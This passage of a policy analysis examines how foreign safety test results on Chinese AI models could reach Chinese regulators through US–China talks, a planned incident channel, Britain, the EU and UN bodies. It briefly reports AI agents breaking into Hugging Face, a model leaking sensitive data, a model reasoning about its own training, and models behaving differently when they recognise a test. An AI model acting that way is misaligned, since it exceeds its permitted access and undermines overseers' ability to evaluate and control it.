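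The two sides may have more in common on loss of control. Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the delegations to talk seriously about it before the September meeting. Bessent includes runaway agents among the risks he wants to cover, and Chen reports that the CAC had just issued a public warning about extreme cases. The delegations might therefore be more willing to consider a result like Apollo Research's, about GLM-5.3 considering the effects of its own training, than a hacking score, even though Apollo's result is much weaker evidence of immediate danger.

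### Talking about AI beside trade

China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue *within* the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and said the follow-up would also be part of those consultations (华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)).

This arrangement has advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of those consultations, so the channel already has routines and staff, and He and Bessent will keep meeting even when AI is not a priority. Vice-Premier He can easily get a ministry's attention. According to Chen, Chinese officials also regarded the AI talks as a major result for the September summit, which gives them a reason to continue the talks.

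The drawback of holding the dialogue alongside a trade negotiation is that anything said there can sound like part of the negotiation. Lü notes that the American side kept chip export controls off the AI agenda. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. CAISI is part of the same department, so a Chinese official who received a CAISI finding that week could reasonably wonder whether it was meant to justify the next restriction.

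Trade talks could also discourage American officials from raising safety findings. The tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and its future was still unsettled after the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the large disputes open. An American negotiator who is close to a deal on soybeans has little reason to strain the talks by bringing up a safety report on Kimi.

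For these reasons MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls handled outside the AI talks. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls and agrees with them on this. Their advice would be easier to follow if the talks had their own delegations.

### Could the Americans table a finding?

Nothing in either government's text prevents US officials from raising a safety finding about a Chinese model, since "risks" covers almost anything. The nearest example comes from Chen, whose anonymous source said that Washington wanted to raise two matters in September: its worry about a future Chinese model with hacking skills like those of Mythos, and its complaint about alleged *distillation*, the training of Chinese models on the output of American ones.

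Neither the complaint about distillation nor the worry about hacking is quite a foreign safety finding. The complaint concerns real companies but is mostly about property, while the worry is about safety but involves a model that, at least in Washington's view, didn't exist yet. Raising both at once is also unwise, because a delegation that hears a safety warning together with an accusation of theft will probably treat both as accusations.

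By 20 September, the Americans could have brought evidence about a named model to the talks, since foreign testers had begun to publish results on GLM-5.3 three days earlier. Neither Xinhua nor the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) mentions GLM-5.3 in its report on the talks, though delegates may have discussed it privately.

Bessent, or an official he brought with him, would be the natural person to raise such a finding. The Commerce Department would first have to pass a CAISI result to the Treasury. Asia Society lists nine parts of the American government with some stake in advanced AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, and finds that none of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy with China. A private firm such as Irregular would need one of the nine as a sponsor. It might also approach Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs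 an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI. Chen reports that Mundie sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals before the September talks.

On the Chinese side, the finding would go to He Lifeng's staff. Where it would go next is a guess. The Commerce Ministry speaks publicly for the consultations, so its officials might handle the paper first, but they don't supervise AI models. He Lifeng could send it to MIIT, which is part of the government he helps run. The CAC is further from his authority, in the part of the system that Cai Qi oversees. A third leader, Ding Xuexiang, coordinates policy on technology and AI, according to Chen. The finding might therefore have to pass from one senior leader's area of responsibility to another's before it reached anyone who could delay a release. If it got there, it would carry far more weight than a complaint from abroad or a note from a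 professor.

The delegation would more likely answer with a complaint of its own. Chinese officials doubt whether Washington regulates its most advanced models enough, and they could cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. When CNBC asked Bessent about that incident, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible and that laboratories must answer for their own conduct. A Chinese official could say the same about Z.ai and suggest that the tester write to the company.

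It would also be awkward for the US government to ask Beijing to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, because it doesn't much like that kind of intervention at home. In early September it urged the G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage rules made specifically for AI.

It is also not obvious that Washington wants to ask. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke on television of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He concluded that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and in AsiaOne's report he doesn't suggest that Beijing should do anything about the models.

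### What the dialogue could do with the two test cases

The service flaw has no place here, because the database would stay open for weeks while two delegations arranged a meeting.

Dangerous capabilities are a suitable subject for talks between governments, but the meetings are too far apart for timely warnings. The dialogue's known dates in 2026 are about two months apart, whereas officials had only four days to respond after the test of Kimi K3. By the next meeting, thousands of people would usually have downloaded the model already.

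CAISI's result on GLM-5.3 could still affect the next meeting. The American delegation could present it with a result on an American model from the same test, and propose that a laboratory in each country run the test on the successor to each model before its release. This would meet Cai's demand for reciprocity and fit Bessent's plan to discuss testing before release. The Chinese delegation could agree without admitting anything about GLM-5.3, but it would need someone who could say whether a Chinese laboratory was able to run the test and whether Z.ai would delay release until it had the result. If the delegation again consisted of trade officials, it would probably only promise to study the proposal.

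## The planned US–China channel for AI incidents

The dialogue meets about every two months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to create a direct channel for alerts about AI incidents. Once it works, an American official could presumably get a message to Beijing within hours. It is less clear whether officials could use it to send a foreign safety finding, because the agreement covers incidents, and a worrying test result may not count as one.

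### What the governments agreed

On 20 September, Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York. Bessent described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted.

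It accepted within the week. After Xi's state visit, each government published one sentence about the channel, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's English version is almost identical but has "AI" instead of "SI".

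Neither sentence contains the national-security threshold that Bessent had proposed five days earlier. The negotiators may have wanted the channel to cover smaller incidents too, or they may just have kept the wording short. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They therefore seem to regard AI incidents as separate from military ones.

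In an interview published on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the agreement, Bessent said he *planned to propose* a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). This leaves it slightly unclear what the two sides had agreed. He may have recorded the interview before the announcement, or he may have meant the detailed rules, which the two sides still had to write.

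### What they have not published

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also gave no start date in his speech of 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

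Bessent described only one AI result after Shenzhen, and it concerned military decisions. A channel that carries messages without imposing rules was probably easier to agree on because it is compatible with both Trump's opposition to global AI regulation and Xi's call for cooperation on safety.

The most important missing detail for a foreign tester is who will staff the Chinese end of the channel. If alerts go to the trade officials around He Lifeng, those officials will have to work out which regulator to call. Geopolitechs reported that the CAC and MIIT had supporting roles in the Geneva talks. A supporting role might be enough here too, if somebody forwards the alert to them the same day.

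The lack of a rule for the receiver matters almost as much, since nothing public obliges the receiver even to confirm that a message arrived. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, says that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The negotiators could not simply adopt China's domestic incident grades, because these measure damage already done and would put most test results at the bottom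 of the scale.

### Whose models does it cover?

Bessent's November speech is the fullest official description of the channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". "Its" could refer to the nation sending the alert or the one receiving it, so the paraphrase leaves unclear whether the United States could use the channel to report incidents involving Chinese models.

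The most natural interpretation is that each government reports on its own country's models. Washington would tell Beijing if OpenAI's agents escaped again, and Beijing would tell Washington if a Chinese company lost control of its agents. A good argument for this arrangement is that the company running a system usually knows first and most when something goes wrong, and that a government reporting its own accident isn't accusing anybody. But on this narrow reading, CAISI could not use the channel for a finding about GLM-5.3, because it is not an American model.

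On a wider reading, either government could send an alert about any serious AI incident, whoever built the model. The two official sentences support this at least as well as the narrow reading, since they mention neither the sender nor the owner of the model. The Straits Times, in its Reuters report of the same speech, also describes the two sides alerting each other to serious incidents, without the words about models. But EconoTimes describes alerts about a serious incident involving a government's "SI models", and an earlier EconoTimes report refers to "each country's superintelligence models". These phrases support the narrow reading but don't settle the question, because neither clearly limits a government to reporting on its own country's models.

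Bessent's reasons for wanting the channel also fit the wider reading better. He told Axios that China hadn't realised how powerful its open-source models were, or that anyone could import them without guardrails. Brown reports that Bessent's talks with He covered non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats. A developer in Beijing can't see what people do with copies of its model in other countries. If a criminal group in Brazil used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a port, an American security firm might well know before anyone in China did. Under the narrow rule, China might be the only government allowed to send the alert, even though it didn't know about the attack.

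Bessent himself gave an example of this problem. He said that a Kimi model had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the episode helped convince Beijing how powerful the technology is. Because the data went from a Chinese model to an American company, a useful alert would have gone from Washington to Beijing, but the narrow reading allows only alerts from Beijing to Washington.

So the wider reading makes more sense, but even that doesn't clearly cover a test result. The official texts and all the reports of Bessent's remarks refer to incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, whereas Irregular's test, in which GLM-5.3 completed three simulated attacks, harmed nobody. The channel has no published rules, so none forbids sending such a result, but Chinese officials might see this as a misuse of the channel and take the next alert less seriously.

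### The IAPS design

The most detailed public design comes from Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They published it as a preview of a longer study, between the Beijing summit in May and the September agreement. The two governments may not follow it, but it answers several questions they have left open.

In this design, the channel only carries information. Participation is voluntary, an alert creates no enforceable duty, and neither side should gain an advantage from the channel. One American worry is that China would demand concessions for joining, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger, so that neither can treat its participation as a favour. They saw signs of this shared concern in the American reaction to Anthropic's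 Mythos model and in China's new interest in AI emergencies.

They would limit the line to shared risks, such as misuse by criminals or terrorists, malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of a model by a third party. The governments would use other channels to discuss attacks that one blames on the other. The line would also exclude intelligence exchange and debates about how to govern AI.

Civilian agencies would run both ends of the channel, because military contacts are more likely to break down when relations worsen. On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department could lead, with support from CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons with Moscow, and CAISI has the technical staff and the contacts at American laboratories. A State Department official might be the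 director, with a deputy from CAISI. The Chinese counterparts would be the Foreign Ministry and the CAC, or the CAC could take the lead so that alerts reach technical staff without first going through the political hierarchy.

This arrangement is better for foreign findings than the current talks. CAISI would both test the models and help host the channel, so it would not need someone at the Treasury to raise its results. On the Chinese side, the CAC can order a company to change its service. Elmgren and Koh also credit the CAC with technical fluency. That may overstate its expertise, since one of its own division heads says China still lacks regular professional testing of AI guardrails, but the CAC at least knows whom to consult.

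The plan has three tiers, which determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. The text of the preview doesn't describe the tiers, but it says the framework draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI companies, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. If the tiers follow those distinctions, a test result would fit best in the information-sharing tier.

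Private companies have no obvious role in either the governments' plan or this one. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is a key missing element. Irregular or Apollo Research would have to persuade CAISI to adopt a finding before anyone could send it. The Chinese recipient would also depend on a company, because Z.ai or Moonshot would hold most of the facts needed to check the alert. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but neither official sentence mentions companies.

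### Is a dangerous capability an incident?

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems such as a decline in a model's accuracy.

Suppose CAISI finds that a Chinese model can break into hospital networks, and its developer will publish the weights on Friday. The finding would fit part of the definition well, because an event only has to *endanger* people. The definition is therefore broader than China's domestic reporting rules or California's law, which mostly require actual harm. A large-scale response would also make sense, because thousands of organisations would need to repair their systems quickly.

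A hacking capability is hard to call a "discrete event", because it is a property of the model and existed before CAISI ran the test. The publication of the weights on Friday is an event, but the developer is doing it on purpose, so it is hardly a malfunction or a compromise. An American official could argue that the hacking skill is "unexpected behavior" if it far exceeds what the developer announced. That argument would probably fail for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai delayed the release over the model's hacking ability.

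One of Elmgren and Koh's examples of an incident is the theft of a leading model's weights by non-state actors, after which copies spread uncontrollably. Washington can send an alert about such a theft. If the developer published the same weights, the definition of an incident would not clearly apply, even though the same criminals would get the model and a hospital would be equally exposed.

Their definition would clearly apply once someone used the model in a serious attack. A finding made before release could only be shared through the routine exchanges they want the two sides to hold between emergencies. They would limit those exchanges to technical incident information too, so a strict official could still refuse the finding. But a hacking score is technical, and CAISI could offer it as a warning of the kind of incident to expect.

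A flaw in a Chinese chat service belongs in this channel only if someone is exploiting it to cause large-scale danger. Otherwise, the developer and CNCERT/CC can deal with it faster.

### What happened to earlier lines

The United States and China already have emergency lines, but officials in Beijing have not used them in several crises. Elmgren and Koh report that Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island in 2001.

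A separate line, the Defense Telephone Link, connects the two defence ministries. Setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, which is half of the four days between the joint test of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. China left the line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after the discovery of a Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023. China never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, which Elmgren and Koh say made the line effectively unusable.

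These are four episodes in 24 years, and people remember them because they went badly, so they can't show how often ordinary calls get through. In all four, the two governments were also in a political dispute, and silence may have been a deliberate message. Washington would usually send a finding about a model's hacking skills when relations are calmer. Still, the record suggests that the line could be useless in a crisis, such as when a cyberattack using a Chinese model has just shut down American hospitals and members of Congress are blaming Beijing.

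The United States can also let a channel lapse. Asia Society points out that neither the Geneva dialogue nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration. A new president could likewise end an AI channel, which is one reason Elmgren and Koh want formal recognition, provisions for renewal and lasting institutional investment.

### Keeping the line in use

The usual proposal in response to this record is to use the line even when nothing is wrong. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. If two engineers exchange a technical note every month, they will know each other's names and have agreed on how to describe a model. Their messages will also look less political, and if one of them stops replying, the other will be able to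 notice before there is an emergency.

Such notes could cover many subjects. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on measuring loss of control and on testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Concordia AI encountered the second problem with DeepSeek's model, so Chinese testers would have something to contribute.

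Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including information that is already public, and negotiate detailed disclosure rules later. This would suit foreign testers well, since many publish their results anyway. CAISI could send its published assessment of GLM-5.3 through the channel without revealing anything new, and Chinese officials could reply with questions about the method or with Chinese test results for an American model.

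I find no evidence in these proposals that routine use would survive a serious quarrel.

In 2022 China cancelled regular military dialogues, so meeting regularly did not protect them. China might be less likely to cancel a civilian channel about hospital networks than talks between generals. But the channel would still operate amid disputes over chips and export controls, which Ng describes as unresolved after Shenzhen. Chan also stressed that an official dialogue needs a "green light from the top" on the Chinese side, and the leaders who give that permission can withdraw it.

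### A worked alert

Suppose the channel exists in roughly the form Elmgren and Koh propose. On Monday, CAISI finishes testing a new Chinese model through the developer's service. The model is much better at breaking into networks than any model people can already download, and the developer plans to publish the weights on Friday. CAISI has written to the developer but has had no answer. A good alert about the model would fit on two pages.

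| Part of the message | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, developer and planned release date |
| Result | Simulated attacks completed, and the score on a public test such as ExploitBench |
| Comparison | The score of the best model that anyone can already download |
| Limits | How CAISI reached the model, whether the developer's filters were on, and which tests it skipped |
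| Systems at risk | The kinds of network exposed, in China as well as abroad |
| Request | Confirmation of receipt, and a call between engineers within 24 hours |

CAISI should leave out working attack code, which would be dangerous if misused, and any guess about who might use the model. It should also leave out the distillation complaint. Lim and Kok report that this complaint became a formal accusation on 8 September, when three American agencies named six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.

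The message contains no request that China stop the release. A junior official couldn't answer such a request, and it would turn a technical notice into the kind of governance dispute that Elmgren and Koh want to keep off the line. The release date is in the first row, and a competent reader will understand its relevance.

An alert about a Chinese model would most likely stall in Washington. Someone at the State Department will ask whether a test result counts as an incident, and it probably doesn't. The Treasury may be close to a trade deal and want to wait a week, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how much Americans know about the model. No rule requires anyone to send the alert, so a single hesitant official could delay it.

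If the message leaves on Monday evening, it arrives in Beijing on Tuesday morning. A Foreign Ministry official reads it first, can't judge the scores, and forwards it to the CAC. The CAC needs technical help, perhaps from CNCERT/CC or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their engineers could rerun the public test through the developer's service on Wednesday if they already have the software and an account. The developer's filters may block the attacks, so the sender has to note in the row on limits that the downloaded weights come without those filters.

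By Thursday the CAC might have a Chinese result that agrees with CAISI's. Someone senior would then have to call the developer and ask for a delay. Two weeks might be acceptable, since Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 by that long on its own. This schedule works only if every step goes right, which is very unlikely when the channel is new and the people at each end don't know each other.

Suppose the alert stalls, the developer publishes the weights, and a month later a criminal gang uses the model to shut down hospitals in Ohio and Chengdu. That is an incident under any of the definitions, and an American official could send the alert with little argument. The message would describe how the gang used the model and what signs of intrusion to look for. CNCERT/CC could warn other Chinese hospitals the same day, and the CAC could tell Chinese cloud companies to stop serving the model, but the gang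 would still have its copy.

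## Other governments and international bodies as carriers

A warning that would stall in Washington might have a better chance of reaching Beijing if another government sent it. Britain tests Chinese models and has held its own official talks on AI with Beijing. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. China also regularly says that AI governance belongs at the United Nations, so a tester might reasonably consider taking a finding there.

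### The UK–China dialogue

British and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the chairs as Sun Xiaobo, then head of the ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. The CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the planning commission sent officials, as did Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI.

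On paper, this arrangement is better than the American one. The British testers' own department met directly with two Chinese bodies that have real power over AI companies, whereas a CAISI result would have to go through the Treasury and then He Lifeng's staff.

But the Chinese summary mentions no tests or particular models. It covers AI's opportunities and challenges, each side's policies, the UN's Global Digital Compact and help for developing countries. Britain had not published a summary when AI Safety in China reviewed the meeting, so the newsletter could say only that the two sides might have discussed advanced AI risks. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London had spoken of the need for risk testing but also warned that "some in the UK" risked stretching the idea of national security too far.

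It is unclear whether the two sides met again in 2026. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a dialogue in Beijing on Wednesday, 20 May 2026, with the same chairs and departments as in 2025. The day and month also match, so MLex may have summarised the 2025 statement by mistake. However, two details suggest a separate meeting in 2026: 20 May fell on a Wednesday that year but on a Tuesday in 2025, and MLex gives Jones a different job title.

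The other evidence doesn't confirm or rule out a second round. Zhang (2026), in *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes*, names three dialogues that the two countries promised in January to hold that year, none of them on AI. In June the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, offered to deepen cooperation on AI and in other fields, but *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't mention any AI meeting held two weeks earlier.

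### What Britain could pass on

The Chinese summary neither prevents UK AISI from sending a result through this dialogue nor provides for it. The institute's agreements with friendlier governments show what such a provision could look like. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists the sharing of information on AI risks and capabilities, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. An agreement with Australia's institute, which UK AISI announced in May 2026, covers research findings. China is not an ally, and in June the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the institute works "with allies" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

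UK AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so British officials would probably have asked Washington before sending the result to Beijing. Asking would have taken some of the four days, and a Chinese reader would still have seen an American agency's name on the first page.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, made the clearest British offer in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026, proposing to work with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety testing. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that she announced no agreement or timetable. In Constantin's words, she also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to give independent testers access before release (*MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026).

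Her proposal covers tests as well as incidents, so it would suit a finding like the one on Kimi K3 better than the planned US–China channel would. Her position as a spy chief complicates the offer, however. Foreign researchers worry that Chinese intelligence reads vulnerability reports, and Chinese officials will probably question why MI6 wants theirs.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) discussed a scientists' proposal that Britain, China and others agree on ways to convene their AI safety authorities in an emergency. It argued that because these steps are unlikely to reveal what either side can do, they suit countries with little trust in each other. A detailed test result reveals more because it shows which attacks British testers know how to measure.

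Beijing doesn't treat Britain as neutral, either. In September 2026 Xi told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the two countries had more common interests than differences (*Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences*, 2026). But two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the warning a smear and said it would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

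That warning was a forecast about the Chinese state rather than a test of a Chinese company's model, so Beijing might react differently to a score for GLM-5.3. But a British finding would come from the same government, and an official who wanted to dismiss it could reuse the wording of China's response to the warning.

### Singapore, France and the European Union

Singapore may be the government best placed to pass findings to Chinese authorities. Its digital ministry has held a policy dialogue with the CAC since 2024, so a Singaporean official could give a finding to the regulator without going through the Foreign Ministry. Singapore also has an AI safety institute.

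Singapore would be hard to persuade, because it would be using up goodwill in Beijing on somebody else's discovery. It would also sensibly want to repeat the test first. With four days left, that might be too slow, although a Singaporean replication would be useful for the developer's next model.

France and China issued a joint declaration on AI during Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024. It is a statement of principles and does not mention exchanging test results. The European Union and China discussed AI in their high-level digital dialogue in September 2023, but that dialogue covers all of digital policy and has rarely taken place.

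The EU's AI Act has a procedure for this kind of finding, which makes it more useful than a dialogue. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that the panel suspects of posing a serious risk in Europe. The alert must name the provider and explain the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, and eventually require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

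A foreign tester can't file an alert herself, but she can send her evidence to a scientist on the panel. Non-European developers of the most capable models must appoint a representative in the EU, even if they publish the weights, which gives the Commission someone to write to. It is unclear which Chinese developers have appointed one.

This procedure leads to Z.ai or Moonshot, not the Chinese government. The Commission could still tell Beijing, and a company facing the loss of European customers might well do so too.

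### China's preference for the United Nations

In September 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change in China's approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should remain the "main channel" for AI governance and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). In her reply to Britain, Mao also said she wanted new rules for AI's cyber risks to come from the UN.

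Sandia National Laboratories found in 2025 that the American government takes a different view of the UN's role. This makes the UN a poor channel for American findings in particular. Sandia's researchers suggested Britain and Japan as partners for Washington if direct talks with Beijing failed.

China's most relevant promise is in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, sharing information about threats, and responding to emergencies. A tester could quote the passage on threat information at the start of a letter to any Chinese body. But the plan isn't binding, names no office to receive the information, and doesn't commit China to accept tests run by another country. In July 2026 Sun, by then the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said that China had made progress in implementing the plan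 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

Countries will recognise each other's tests more easily if they test for the same things. MIIT's research academy CAICT compared Chinese and foreign safety tests in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, it found that the methods overlap, but that foreign testers concentrate on extreme risks and Chinese testers on compliance with domestic law and values. Hacking is an exception. CAICT tested 15 Chinese coding models, rated two of them high-risk and found that non-experts could get working attack code in about a third of attempts. Its staff would therefore find a foreign result on hacking familiar, but perhaps not one on biological risks.

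Experts on a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further than the plan in a November 2025 report led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They proposed a UN-centred system of cross-border warnings, with shared testing tools and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. Such a system would be almost ideal for reporting a dangerous capability, but it doesn't exist, and AI Safety in China points out that official accounts of the conference's main sessions didn't mention AI safety.

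### The international bodies

| Body | China's place in it | Procedure for a finding about one model |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Two of the 40 members are Chinese | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Takes part, like any UN member | None, though a delegate could mention one in a speech |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founder | None known |
| International network of government AI testers | Not a founding member, and apparently still outside | Members can compare results among themselves |

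The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's members serve as individuals, and one of the two Chinese members is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. They summarise existing research in a yearly report, which informs governments without recommending policy, and they do not run tests. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, which is another reason for CAISI to use a different channel.

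The Global Dialogue is the yearly meeting where governments discuss that report. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the 2027 meeting will be in New York. China and Zambia also co-chair a looser UN group on helping developing countries use AI. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that more than 120 representatives came to a meeting of the group in May 2026. The group deals with training and access, not warnings about models.

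Xi presented the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says others see the organization as a rival to American-led efforts. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the founding agreement on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

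China has more influence in this organization than in any of the others, so officials in Beijing might consider a finding that its staff took up. But none of those five countries is known for testing advanced models. A Western tester would also hesitate to send details of a model's hacking or biological capabilities to a body whose members include Iran.

The testers' network has the opposite problem, because its members understand the evidence but China is not one of them. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched it in November 2024. They run joint exercises to find out why two institutes get different scores for the same model. The World Internet Conference report complains that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border evaluations, which is presumably a criticism of this network. The two sides have, however, met at CnAISDA's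 workshop in Shanghai.

A finding about chemical weapons could also go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China is a member and has hosted a workshop with the organisation on AI and chemical safety. The organisation's staff could judge whether a model's instructions would work, although its inspections cover what governments and factories do with chemicals, not what AI models can explain. There is no equivalent for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

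### What a third party costs

Chinese authorities have one less easy reason to ignore a finding when it comes from a government or international body with no stake in American chip policy. The carrier also has to understand the finding. Each government that relays it will want its own specialists to check the result and its diplomats to approve the wording, and both take days.

Findings also lose detail because diplomats tend to cut the technical parts of a document first. The phrase "serious cyber capabilities" gives an engineer at CNCERT/CC much less to work with than a score and a list of completed attacks, and any questions the engineer has must go back through the same offices. The tester can avoid much of this by attaching the full technical note and giving a direct contact.

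If the institutes of Britain, Japan and Singapore each ran the same test and got similar scores, Chinese officials would find the results harder to dismiss than a single government's finding. Japan's institute has already tested GLM-5.3, so a joint result is realistic. Joint testing would suit a model that is already public better than one due out within days.

None of this gives the third party any power over the developer. Britain may get some political influence from its G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to pursue global guardrails, but acknowledges that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

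### One finding through London

Suppose UK AISI finds on a Monday that a new Chinese model can break into simulated hospital networks. The developer already sells access to the model and will publish the weights that Friday. As with Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the test.

The institute tells its department that evening. The Foreign Office has to agree to the message, and so does the US government if CAISI took part. With luck, the British embassy in Beijing delivers a two-page note to Sun's office on Wednesday. Embassy staff attended the 2025 dialogue, so they should know whom to call.

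Sun's office can't assess the scores or give the CAC orders, so the note will probably still be at the Foreign Ministry on Friday. The embassy could improve the odds by sending copies to the CAC and MIIT officials who came to the dialogue, and UK AISI could send its test to the Shanghai AI Laboratory the same day. Britain would at least learn that the note had arrived, because its embassy can phone and ask, whereas a security firm that wrote to a complaint office couldn't expect confirmation.

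### The same finding through the United Nations

Suppose the tester gives her result to a member of the UN panel. The panel summarises published research, so she has to publish first, and the developer will see the result before any diplomat does. The panel's members then have to decide whether to include one test of one model in a report that covers all of AI. If they do, it will probably appear in a sentence about open-weight models in general, without the developer's name.

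Governments would discuss that sentence in New York in 2027, months after the release, and by then the developer would probably have published the weights of another model. The sentence could still have some effect, because Beijing would find it awkward to reject a conclusion from a UN panel with two Chinese members, and Chinese experts who want tests before release could cite it while their government drafts an AI law.

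## How Chinese authorities have received foreign findings about AI

Most foreign testers have published their results rather than taking them to ministries or UN panels. Publishing requires no permission, and an engineer at the CAC can read a report as soon as it goes online. But nobody in China has to respond, so outsiders can judge a report's reception only from what officials and developers say and do afterwards. Officials have publicly reacted to bans and accusations, but public reactions to test scores are much harder to find.

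### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

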